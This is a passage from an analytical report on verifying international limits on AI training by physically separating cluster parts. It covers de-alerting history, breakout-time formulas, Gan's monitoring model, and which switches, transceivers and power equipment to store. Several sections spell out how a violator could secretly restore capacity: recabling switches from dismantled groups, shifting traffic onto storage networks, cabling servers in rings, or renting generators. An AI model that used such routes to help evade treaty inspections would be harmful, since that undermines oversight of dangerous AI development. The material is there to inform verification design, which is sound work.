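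Some analysts proposed changing the military's orders and leaving the hardware as it was. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis proposed that the president order the military to plan for retaliation days after an attack instead of minutes. In its defence act for 2019, Congress asked for a study of the broader question of decision time, which became *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. New orders cost less than new hardware measures, but a president can reverse them immediately and a rival cannot check them.

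### What governments did, and what they never agreed

On 27 September 1991, soon after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert. Some had stood ready for decades to take off within minutes. Crews unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons and stored them. Bush also took 450 silo-based Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert. These steps took only a few days. A week later, Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. He also promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness and to keep rail-based missiles in their garrisons.

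Supporters cite these steps as proof that de-alerting is practical. Ford considers them a poor precedent because the two countries mostly de-alerted weapons they no longer wanted and kept powerful missile forces ready to fire. Bailey and Barish count the Minuteman II stand-down as deactivation, since the United States was already due to destroy those missiles and had destroyed the last of their silos by the end of 1997. They count the bombers as real de-alerting, because the Air Force kept the aircraft and could rearm them. The 1991 steps are good evidence that a government can quickly stand down weapons it can spare, but weaker evidence about weapons it considers essential.

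Some later steps went further than others. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews could reload the target coordinates within seconds. In 1997 the US Air Force took the B-1B bomber out of its nuclear war plan but kept a plan to bring it back within six months. Britain announced in 1998 that its patrolling submarine would need days' rather than minutes' notice to fire, but refused to store the warheads ashore.

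The United States and Russia never agreed on verified de-alerting of the missiles they meant to keep. They came closest in 1997, when Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that by the end of 2003 they would deactivate the missiles due for elimination under the START II treaty, but the treaty never took effect. In 1999 the Pentagon told Congress that many de-alerting measures were impossible to verify and that the verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, would be dangerous in a crisis. Most of the proposals relied on inspections under the START treaties, and those inspections have ended. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) observes that the United States and Russia have no arms control between them for the first time since 1972.

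### Which arguments apply without a first strike

The participants in this debate were discussing only missiles, so applying their arguments to AI hardware requires inference. The fear of an attack on the depots applies least well. Stored warheads are supposed to deter an attack, so destroying them removes the deterrent. Network switches are not a deterrent, so if saboteurs burned down a warehouse of them, the owner would lose training capacity until it could buy replacements, but it could still defend itself. It would therefore have much less reason to act in a panic.

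The supporters' best reply is weaker for AI hardware for the same reason. A hidden reserve of a few hundred warheads is reassuring because it can deter an attacker about as well as a few thousand. Nobody has identified a comparable point at which more AI training capacity stops mattering, so a country allowed to keep one small cluster intact would still worry if its rival began restoring a hundred large ones.

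A race to re-alert can occur whenever finishing first brings a lasting advantage, even without a first strike. The size of that advantage between AI powers directly affects how much delay a separation agreement needs. Unequal timing also remains a problem, since one country may have more technicians, better-organised depots or its own switch factories. Karas concluded that any plan for de-alerting needs an equally careful plan for re-alerting. A separation agreement would likewise need rules on who may take parts out of storage, in what order and after how much notice, and on whether the parties may rehearse.

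Hidden reserves are a problem for any capability that an owner stores in parts, but the quantities involved make them easier for inspectors to detect in the case of AI hardware. A cheater would need many switches, and random checks are much better at finding large violations than small ones. Karas's advice to prioritise monitoring missiles over depots also suggests that inspectors should give priority to the data centre, where any spare parts would eventually have to be installed.

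The history of 1991 is less encouraging, because governments gave up quick access to weapons they were planning to scrap. They resisted for decades when outsiders asked them to do the same with the missiles they valued most. Frontier training clusters are among their owners' most valuable machines, so negotiators should expect similar resistance.

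## Setting how much delay the separation must buy

Separation succeeds if other parties can stop a violator before it finishes training a forbidden model. The designer therefore has to meet this condition:

reassembly time + training time > detection time + decision time + action time + margin

The left side is the breakout time. The right side is the time other parties need, plus an allowance for mistakes and bad luck. Both times start when the violator decides to restore its cluster. Applying the condition to stored AI parts is an inference, but arms controllers have long thought in these terms. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START treaty, which distinguished among collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

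Suppose, for illustration, that governments need two weeks to decide on a response and two months to carry it out, and want a margin of one month. The table shows how long reassembly would have to take, in months.

| Case | Detection time | 3 months of training left | 1.5 months left | 2 weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open withdrawal | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Secret restoration, monthly inspections | Up to 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
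| Secret restoration, quarterly inspections | Up to 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 |

When a party withdraws openly, everyone knows at once, so a few weeks of reassembly may be enough delay if that party still has a whole training run to complete. A party that secretly restores its hardware can start the day after an inspection and use the full interval before the next one. The middle column covers a developer that resumes a half-finished run from a saved copy.

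The benefit of a longer reassembly time depends on how the other parties would respond to a violation. If they would impose sanctions or sabotage the cluster, each extra week of reassembly gives them another week to do so. But if they would restart their own training, they have to reassemble too, and the two delays cancel out. If they catch a violator after three months, it stays at least three months ahead, whether reassembly takes two weeks or a year. In that case, a longer reassembly helps only by giving inspectors more chance to notice it before training begins.

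*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which inspectors could be on site about a week after a complaint. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours after the agreement's Executive Council calls for an inspection. However, the council decides by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either might be able to block an inspection of itself.

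### Matching inspections to reassembly time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, bases its inspection goals on how quickly a state could make a bomb. For each material, it estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The conversion time is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for their pure compounds, 1 to 3 months for spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

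The agency aims to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors most often check the material that could be made into a weapon soonest. The goals are a compromise between speed and cost. The one-month goal is longer than the time needed to turn metal into weapon parts, so a state could finish the parts before the agency expected to detect the diversion.

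For a separated cluster, the same reasoning gives the longest safe interval between inspections:

inspection interval = reassembly time + training time − decision time − action time − margin

If reassembly took two months and training took three, inspectors would have to visit at least every six weeks, given the response times above. If reassembly and training took two weeks each, the calculated interval would be negative, meaning that even continuous monitoring would leave too little time to respond.

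The formula assumes that a visit always reveals a violation. If each visit has an even chance of doing so, inspectors need four visits to reach a 94 per cent chance, so monthly inspections provide warning in four months instead of one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, also points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, that a developer who has just seen the auditors leave knows it has a month before they return. Plan A would instead publish logs of research activity in real time. Unannounced visits would also help, because a violator could not plan around them.

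### How growing computing power shortens the response window

The economist Gan has modelled how long two rivals could keep up a pause when each might cheat. The model does not include stored parts, but it shows how the response window can shrink while both sides obey the rules.

In the main example, a leader and a follower both stop improving their AI, with the follower six months behind. If the follower cheats, it progresses in two ways:

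follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader's work. Each month it closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap (δ = 0.106), and at first it accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. It weakens as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead. Gan assumed both of these figures, taking them from the AI Futures Project, and fitted the diffusion rate to them.

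Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats later starts from the same capability but with more hardware, so it catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheats after one year, and 5.74 months if it cheats after two.

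The model then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring produces findings at a rate of m per month, the chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a successful secret breakout. A cheat that the other side catches in time ends in the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

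m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 per unit, monitoring (m) can't exceed 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this window in month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed for voluntary cooperation would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating.

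A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, even at the start. At the assumed cost, the two countries could not sustain an agreement. At half the cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and they could at least begin one. A slower response by the leader also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart its own programme, the agreement lasts until month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it needs two, until month 10.9.

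Gan describes these calibrations as illustrative and says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Being overtaken is also treated as decisive in the model, although in the same simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced capability first. The 6.89-month figure is therefore no basis for a treaty, but the direction of the result holds as long as computing power keeps growing.

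Deterrence in this model also provides only weak safety. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret breakout still has a 68 per cent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

The effects of separation have to be inferred from the model. If both countries need the same time to reassemble and would respond by restarting, the window stays about the same, for the reason given above. But if the leader takes one month longer than the follower to reassemble, the effect is the same as a one-month delay in its response, and the agreement ends about four months earlier. If the other parties would respond by means other than restarting, reassembly lengthens the window, but reassembly time would still have to increase by more than six months over two years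 to offset growing computing power. Freezing the number and quality of accelerators would prevent that growth and so stop the window from shrinking.

### Notice before withdrawal

A notice period adds delay only if the leaving country keeps its parts in storage until the period ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, while Scher's draft requires 12 months. Among existing treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, the Outer Space Treaty requires one year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

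The two AI proposals differ because they guard against different dangers. Finke is concerned that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips and start building a data centre. Members would need to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

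Scher and colleagues are more concerned about a country that leaves. During its 12 months' notice, it must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to approved parties outside its territory, or permanently disable them, under supervision. After it leaves, it still faces sabotage or military action if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence.

These terms are much stricter than separation, because a government that complied with them when it left would have no cluster to reassemble. However, a government that leaves in order to train AI has little reason to hand over its chips. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced that it would be out the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice.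 A cautious designer would therefore set the reassembly time as if there were no notice period, unless the departing government cannot access its parts until the notice ends.

Finke's argument also puts an upper limit on the delay. Suppose an outsider starts building a data centre that will open in four months, and a member gives notice the same day. If reassembly takes two months, the member can start training two months after the outsider with four months' notice, or ten months after with 12 months' notice. A delay that protects members from one another can therefore leave them all exposed to an outsider. The agreement could let members release their parts together, without notice, if they all agreed that an outsider was catching up, but this would give each member a veto.

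### A false alarm between equals

In a hypothetical case, two countries have equal numbers of accelerators and stored parts. A camera fails at one country's depot, and the other country cannot tell whether trucks have left, so it begins to reassemble its own clusters as a precaution. The first country sees the work and does the same. Each now has evidence that the other is about to resume training, though neither wanted to.

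A two-month reassembly leaves far more time to respond than the Russian radar crews had in 1995. If inspectors can reach the depot in about a week, they can count the crates long before reassembly ends. This requires both governments to keep admitting inspectors during a crisis, and critics of de-alerting doubted that they would.

Reassembling a cluster as a precaution could also provoke an attack. Scher's draft permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on credible evidence that a country "imminently intends" to develop superintelligence illegally. A rival might read a half-rebuilt cluster as such evidence. The agreement would need to state whether a worried party may start reassembling and how much it may rebuild.

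A small head start matters more when training is short. If a cluster needs a year to reach the forbidden result, a rival that is ten days behind can still respond, but if training takes two weeks, the country that started first may finish before its rival has done much. Gan's results suggest that countries with equal capability have the least room for error. Any secret advance by one of them puts it ahead at once. If a cheater needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress to win, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the agreement can't start.

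Equal reassembly times would help somewhat, because neither country would have to move early to make up for being slow. But the country that started first would still be ahead by however long the other took to notice. Longer reassembly times give inspectors more time to clear up a mistake, but they are also harder to make equal. If one country works 10 per cent faster than planned, it gains about six days on a two-month reassembly and five weeks on a 12-month one.

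Staged release looks more promising. Suppose a custodian returned a tenth of each country's parts every two weeks and let inspectors visit before each new batch. If the inspectors settled a false alarm within ten days of the first batch, each country would have only a tenth of its parts to send back. Full restoration would take at least 18 weeks from the first batch. This works only if neither country can seize the remaining parts and a tenth of a cluster cannot train anything dangerous.

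A country might also fail to respond to real cheating. In one of Gan's scenarios, racing carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the leader preferred to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart became credible only after about six months of safety research. Until then, a follower that understood this could cheat without fearing a race.

### The danger of idle accelerators

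Separation preserves the accelerators, so if the agreement collapsed, all of their training capacity would be available again once crews had reinstalled the parts. In its objection to Plan A, Forethought argues that such a stockpile also makes the pause unstable. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, a country that suspected its rival of starting one would be tempted to go first.

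Unused software adds to the problem. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the banned ones almost immediately, because published algorithms can't be locked away like hardware. They would shorten its training time just as extra accelerators would.

One reader of Forethought's post objected that more chips cannot compress a year of progress into a day, because some experiments take a fixed time and researchers need their results to plan the next ones. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme estimates. But even if the process took two weeks, which is Forethought's figure for a collapse in 2033, reassembly would have to provide nearly all the delay, as in the last column of the first table.

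Kokotajlo accepts that the concern is real. He told 80,000 Hours that he would be "very happy" with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms. He still prefers to let computing power grow, partly because governments can destroy data centres but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also expects larger versions of familiar systems to be safer than new designs, which could break existing safety techniques. Spare computing power would also let developers use safer methods, even ones that need ten times as much computing.

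His argument about reversibility depends on someone destroying the new data centres when the deal fails. Separation is meant to avoid relying on such destruction, so it fits better with the version he calls acceptable, in which nobody builds new data centres. If the parties allow growth, they will have to lengthen the reassembly time as computing power increases. With the fivefold speed-up that the AI Futures Project expects from ten times the computing power, a three-month process would take 18 days, and the parties would have to add about ten weeks of reassembly to keep the same breakout time. Another tenfold increase would require only about two weeks more, because almost all the delay would already come from reassembly.

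## Choosing which parts to remove from a training cluster

Once the parties know how much delay they need, the designer can choose which parts to store. The choice depends on what the agreement forbids. Under a total halt, the accelerators should not run at all, whereas under a ban on large training runs, they should keep serving users. No published source sets out criteria for this choice, so the five tests below and the ratings in the table are inferences from how clusters work.

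### Five tests for a candidate part

The parts removed must be ones that large-scale training cannot run without. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls fast communication between accelerators a key requirement for training the most advanced models. But engineers design large clusters to keep working when some parts fail. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes a training job on 75,000 accelerators that slowed briefly when a switch failed, then continued almost as before. A custodian therefore has to remove nearly all the parts of a given kind.

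Technicians must also be able to remove and reinstall the part without damage. They routinely replace plug-in parts such as transceivers, although Araujo and colleagues note that repairing one link tends to disturb the links next to it.

The removed parts should be hard to replace. Inspectors need to be able to count them and tell them apart, preferably by serial number. If the agreement permits inference, the cluster has to be able to run it without those parts.

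| Part | Large-scale training fails without it | Comes out undamaged | Easy to count and identify | Hard to replace | Inference continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-out switches | Yes, if nearly all are gone | Yes | Yes, thousands per cluster | Moderately | Yes, if each model fits in a server, rack or remaining group |
| Optical transceivers | Yes, where links are optical | Yes, but dirt can spoil them | Serial numbers, but hundreds of thousands | Moderately | As for switches |
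| Network cards | Yes | Usually, after opening every server | Yes, about one per accelerator | Moderately | Yes, if the cards for outside traffic stay |
| Cables | Yes | Yes | Poorly | No | As for switches |
| Host memory | Yes, if all of it is gone | Only if it sits in sockets | Serial numbers, but very many modules | Depends on the market | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | No | Only as part of the accelerator | Yes | No |
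| Power shelves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderately | No |
| Transformers | Yes | Yes, with heavy equipment | Yes, tens or hundreds per site | Yes, for large ones | No |
| Cooling units | Yes | Yes, after draining | Yes | Moderately | No |

Operators cannot remove high-bandwidth memory without ruining the accelerator, because manufacturers bond it into the same package as the processor. It would be the best choice if scarcity were the only criterion, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the features that identify an AI chip.

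Host memory is the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processor. A server can't start without any, and inference uses a lot of it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) says that servers can keep the context of users' conversations in host memory and move it to the accelerators at tens of gigabytes per second.

Network cards are better candidates for removal, but in a cluster of 65,536 accelerators with four per server, technicians would have to open 16,384 servers. Zhao and colleagues also want manufacturers to build the cards' functions into the processor package, where technicians could not remove them separately.

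### Why removing power or cooling stops inference too

Transformers lower the voltage of the electricity supplied to the site, and power shelves in each rack convert it to the direct current that the servers use. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, which the cooling units carry away. Without cooling, the accelerators would slow down and then switch themselves off within minutes.

Removing power or cooling equipment affects both training and inference, because an accelerator needs power and gives off heat whichever calculation it performs. Removing only some of it can sharply reduce inference capacity without preventing training. Pilz and colleagues report that Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, had 200,000 accelerators and needed about 300 megawatts. If a custodian removed enough transformers to leave 30 megawatts, the owner would lose nine-tenths of its capacity to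 serve users but could still run about 20,000 accelerators with their fast network intact. That is enough to train a large model, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048.

The same property is an advantage if the goal is a total halt. Transformers are few and easy to spot. A site like Colossus would have about 120 if each served 2.5 megawatts. An owner could get around their removal by renting generators or moving the accelerators to another building with power.

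### The parts in an idealised cluster

The network is the only part of a cluster that a custodian can remove while leaving inference largely intact. The most common network layout in modern data centres is the fat tree, according to *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026). A fat tree arranges its switches in tiers. Each switch below the top tier uses half its ports to connect downwards and half to connect upwards, so the network has as much capacity between tiers as at the bottom.

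A three-tier fat tree built from switches with k ports each has

accelerators = k³/4

switches = 5k²/4

*FatPaths* (2019) derives these formulas by dividing the switches into five sets of k²/4. Two sets form the bottom tier, two the middle and one the top. Each bottom switch connects to k/2 accelerators, assuming one network card per accelerator.

With 64-port switches, the network connects 65,536 accelerators. It needs 2,048 switches in the bottom tier, 2,048 in the middle and 1,024 at the top, or 5,120 in all. There are 65,536 links between the accelerators and the bottom tier, and another 65,536 between each pair of neighbouring tiers, for a total of 196,608. If every link is optical and has its own transceiver at each end, the cluster has 393,216 transceivers.

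Zhao and colleagues count 131,072 links in a network of this size because they leave out the links to the accelerators. Those links are the most likely to be copper, which needs no transceivers. Weckel (2025), in *AI Networking*, shows copper between servers and the first switch and fibre above it. A cluster wired that way would have 262,144 transceivers, two per fibre link. The number can be lower, since one module may serve several links. In a cluster that Araujo and colleagues describe, one faulty transceiver interrupted four links.

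Switches are much quicker to count than transceivers. If checking a switch took a minute and scanning a transceiver took ten seconds, one inspector would need about 11 eight-hour days for the switches and 137 for all the transceivers.

The parts are valuable, but a government could afford duplicates. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network of this size costs $491 million, or about $7,500 per accelerator, while the hardware in Colossus cost about $35,000 per accelerator. The cluster's 327,680 switch ports are only about 0.3 per cent of the 110 to 120 million that Weckel expected manufacturers to ship in 2025, although many of the ports shipped would be slower.

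### What remains without the top tier

If a custodian removes the 1,024 top-tier switches, the cluster splits into 64 groups of 1,024 accelerators. The network within each group is as fast as before, but no links connect the groups.

A group of 1,024 accelerators is still a substantial machine, half the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a Japanese cluster, calculates that about 800 accelerators are enough to continue training a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) within four months.

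The groups also grow as switches gain ports, because each group contains k²/4 accelerators. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) assumes switches with twice the capacity, which provide 128 ports at the same speed. A three-tier network of these switches would break into groups of 4,096 accelerators.

A more serious problem is that the owner could reconnect the groups by moving cables. All the switches in this idealised network are identical, so the owner could dismantle 16 of the 64 groups and use their 1,024 switches as a new top tier. That would rejoin the other 48 groups at full speed into a cluster of 49,152 accelerators, three-quarters of the original. Even if the custodian also took the transceivers from both ends of the top-tier links, the owner could use transceivers from dismantled groups to rejoin 42 groups, or 43,008 accelerators.

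Removing the top two tiers of switches (3,072 switches) would leave the accelerators connected only in groups of 32. But the remaining 2,048 switches could be rewired into a complete network for 24,576 accelerators.

A violator might settle for a much smaller cluster. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 accelerators, the number in six groups. Crews could use the switches from two dismantled groups to join six others, and would have to connect only about 6,000 links to the new top tier.

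The designer can respond by having inspectors check the cabling, or by removing every scale-out switch. Even without switches, an owner could cable servers directly to one another, because in the ring all-reduce, a common way of averaging corrections, each server exchanges data only with its two neighbours. A large, simple ring would be fragile, since one broken link would stop it, but this possibility is still a good reason to store the transceivers along with the switches. Inspectors would also have to check that the ports on the network cards stay empty, because short copper cables could join neighbouring racks without transceivers.

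### How a real cluster differs

The largest new clusters use fewer tiers of switches. Araujo and colleagues, who include engineers from OpenAI and Microsoft, point out that three tiers of 64-port switches can't join 100,000 accelerators at full speed. They split each accelerator's 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit connections, each to a separate network called a plane. A switch that offers 64 ports at 800 gigabits can offer 512 at 100 gigabits, so two tiers are enough for 131,072 accelerators. Each plane has 512 switches in its lower tier and 256 in its upper tier.

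OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that the company's supercomputer in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater machines use networks of this kind. Oracle's *Introduction* to its own version confirms that the Abilene network has two tiers and several planes.

The table compares the eight-plane design with the idealised fat tree. The last three rows are calculations from the published layouts.

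| | Three-tier fat tree | Two-tier, eight-plane design |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Switches | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Switches in the top tier | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Accelerators per group without the top tier | 1,024 | 256 |
| Accelerators an owner could rejoin at full speed by recabling | At least 49,152 | At least 65,536 |
| Share of the original cluster | 75 per cent | 50 per cent |

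The newer design suits separation better in some ways. It has fewer switches per accelerator to remove and store, and its leftover groups are a quarter of the size. Recabling also restores a smaller share of the cluster, although that share contains more accelerators.

However, the planes make partial removal almost useless. If a custodian removed seven of the eight planes, every accelerator would still have a 100-gigabit connection to every other. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, sending each step's 4 gigabytes over the remaining plane would take 0.32 seconds, compared with 5 seconds of calculation. Traffic within each copy of the model would slow training further, but not nearly enough to prevent it. The software that keeps a job running when switches break would handle the missing planes in the same way.

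Actual wiring can also differ from the diagram. One production cluster in the same paper splits each connection into four instead of eight, so each lower switch would serve 128 network cards. Each server has four cards, which connect to different switches, and fast links inside the server join the accelerators behind them, so the groups would contain at least 512 accelerators rather than 128. They could be larger if the links within a rack joined servers from different groups. A designer needs the site's wiring plan to know which groups would remain.

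### The networks that have to stay

Data centres have other networks besides the one for training. The front-end network carries users' requests and the model's answers, so inference needs it. Weckel puts its speed at roughly a tenth of the scale-out network's. A data centre may also have a storage network for loading models and data. In DeepSeek's cluster, every server of eight accelerators had an extra 400-gigabit-per-second connection for storage, or 50 gigabits per second per accelerator. At that rate, sending the 4 gigabytes in the example would take 0.64 seconds, so an owner that had given up all its training switches could move the traffic to the storage network and lose little time.

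The custodian therefore has to slow these networks down as well, which inference can tolerate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates the traffic for a group of 128 accelerators and Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Conventional training would need to move about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction between groups, while text inference would need about 85 kilobytes per second. That report suggests a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second).

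Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured a similar gap on two small servers. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between them, and text inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second, which exceeds the 1-megabit limit, so they used a limit of 1 megabyte per second. Their four accelerators don't represent a commercial service well, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion probably holds for ordinary pretraining.

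Loading a model is harder, because transferring Llama at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days. *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes allowing fast transfers at set times, perhaps once every 48 hours. Owners could also keep copies of their models on disks inside each group, so that they need fast transfers less often.

Crews can do this work most cleanly where a cluster's training and storage networks are already separate. SAKURAONE uses different equipment for each, so a custodian could remove one network and throttle the other.

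### Parts for a ban on large training

If a ban covers only large training runs, the best parts to remove are the scale-out switches and their transceivers. How many switches the custodian can remove depends on how much hardware a permitted model needs. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could run eight copies of a trillion-parameter model for interactive use. If each copy fits in one rack, the custodian can remove every scale-out switch.

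Older clusters, built from servers of eight accelerators, are harder to treat this way. Many large models consist of "experts", sections that work on different pieces of text, and operators spread these over many accelerators. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical limit of about 67 tokens per second for each user over 400-gigabit connections between servers, compared with about 1,200 over the much faster links inside a 72-accelerator rack. An operator of older servers therefore needs some scale-out switches even to serve large models at a reasonable speed. The custodian could leave the bottom tier in place, but inspectors would then have to make sure that its upward ports stayed empty.

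How the agreement defines "large" also matters. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a limit can apply to the total computation in a training run or to the speed of processing. Removing switches limits speed by limiting how many accelerators can work together. It limits the total much less, because a small group can train for longer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses totals and has inspectors monitor smaller runs, so under its rules separation would supplement that monitoring but could not replace it.

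### Parts for a total halt

To enforce a total halt, the custodian would have to remove power or cooling equipment, because removing only the switches would leave every server or rack working by itself. Power shelves are the most convenient, since technicians can slide them out of a rack and store them on ordinary shelving. Large transformers are harder to replace, but moving them takes cranes and specialist crews, and the site may need some of them for lighting, security and the inspectors' equipment.

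Removing the switches and transceivers as well as the power equipment would be sensible, because an owner that found another source of power could otherwise start a large training run at once. This would not add the full delay of reinstalling the extra parts, because separate crews could reinstall them and the power equipment at the same time. Reassembly would then take as long as the slower job.

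## Removing parts from rack-scale systems and co-packaged optics

Newer AI hardware has fewer separate parts than the idealised cluster in the previous section. Manufacturers now build the scale-up network into the rack and have begun to build the optical parts of the scale-out network into the switch. A custodian can still take such a cluster apart, but the pieces are larger and more expensive, and some contain coolant.

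### How a 72-accelerator rack fits together

NVIDIA's (2025) user guide describes one such system, the GB200 rack. The rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, and nine switch trays for NVLink, the company's scale-up network. The trays slide in like drawers and plug into a backplane of copper cables at the rear, which connects the accelerators to the switches. Power shelves feed the trays through a metal bar, and pipes carry coolant to the processors.

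All 72 accelerators therefore share one scale-up network. Each can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, compared with 50 over the 400-gigabit network card that connects it to other racks.

The successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, has the same number of trays and twice the NVLink speed. Tom's Hardware, which saw racks running OpenAI workloads, reports that the backplane contains 5,000 copper cables totaling more than two miles. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that the system had shipped. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the product brought in the $20 billion in its first quarter. If we assume a rack costs $5 million, that revenue would cover at most 4,000 racks, or 288,000 accelerators.

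Google's TPUs reached rack scale before Nvidia's GB200 (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, 2026). A pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs joins up to 9,216 accelerators in one scale-up network, with copper inside each rack and fibre between racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 accelerators across 16 racks, using thousands of plug-in optical transceivers. If a custodian removed only the scale-out network from either system, the very fast scale-up network would still connect hundreds or thousands of accelerators. But crews can unplug Huawei's transceivers, unlike Nvidia's copper backplane, which is part of the rack.

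### What technicians can take out

The table compares three kinds of parts that a custodian could remove from GB200 racks. The entry for switch trays assumes that the scale-out links are already gone.

| Parts removed | Number per rack | Largest group left | Who can do the work | Coolant to drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers or cables at the scale-out network cards | 72 | 72 accelerators | Data-centre staff (inferred) | No |
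| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 4 accelerators, over slower links (inferred) | Trained technicians | Yes |
| Power supply modules | 48 | None | The owner's staff | No |

Removing the scale-out links from older servers leaves groups of eight connected accelerators, but removing them from a rack-scale system leaves 72, enough for the rack's own training ability to matter. Weckel also expected rack power to rise from 100 kilowatts in 2025 to 1 megawatt in 2028. In *Nvidia exec on progress of CPO production and pluggable optics*, Chen (2026) reports that Gilad Shainer, who runs Nvidia's networking business, calls the whole data centre the unit of computing.

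Removing the switch trays would stop the rack from working as a single system, but it would also slow inference for large models, which rely on the network inside the rack. That makes it a poor choice for a ban that covers only large training runs.

Removing a switch tray also takes some work. Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* has a technician power off the tray, disconnect its cables and slide it out. The required equipment includes a mechanical lift, an air compressor, containers for the drained coolant, a nitrogen cylinder, covers for the electrical connectors and a spill kit. To put a tray back, Lenovo's *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack* has the technician check the pressure of the nitrogen inside, release the nitrogen and pump in fresh coolant. The pressure reading would be useful to a custodian, because a stored tray that has lost its nitrogen has probably leaked.

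Each time technicians remove a tray, they might bend the pins that connect it to the backplane, let dirt into the coolant couplings or spill liquid on other equipment. Lenovo also warns against leaving several trays open at once, because the rack could tip over. Inspectors should therefore avoid having trays pulled out just to look at them, and the parties should rehearse reassembly on a few racks rather than all of them.

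A custodian would also need the manufacturer's cooperation. Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* allows only Lenovo-certified technicians to remove switch trays. In the service manual for its own version of the rack, NVIDIA (2025) lets customers replace only power supplies, the modules that manage them, and cache drives. Replacements must come from NVIDIA, and using other components voids the system's safety listing. An owner would reasonably want written confirmation from the manufacturer that a custodian's work would not end the warranty.

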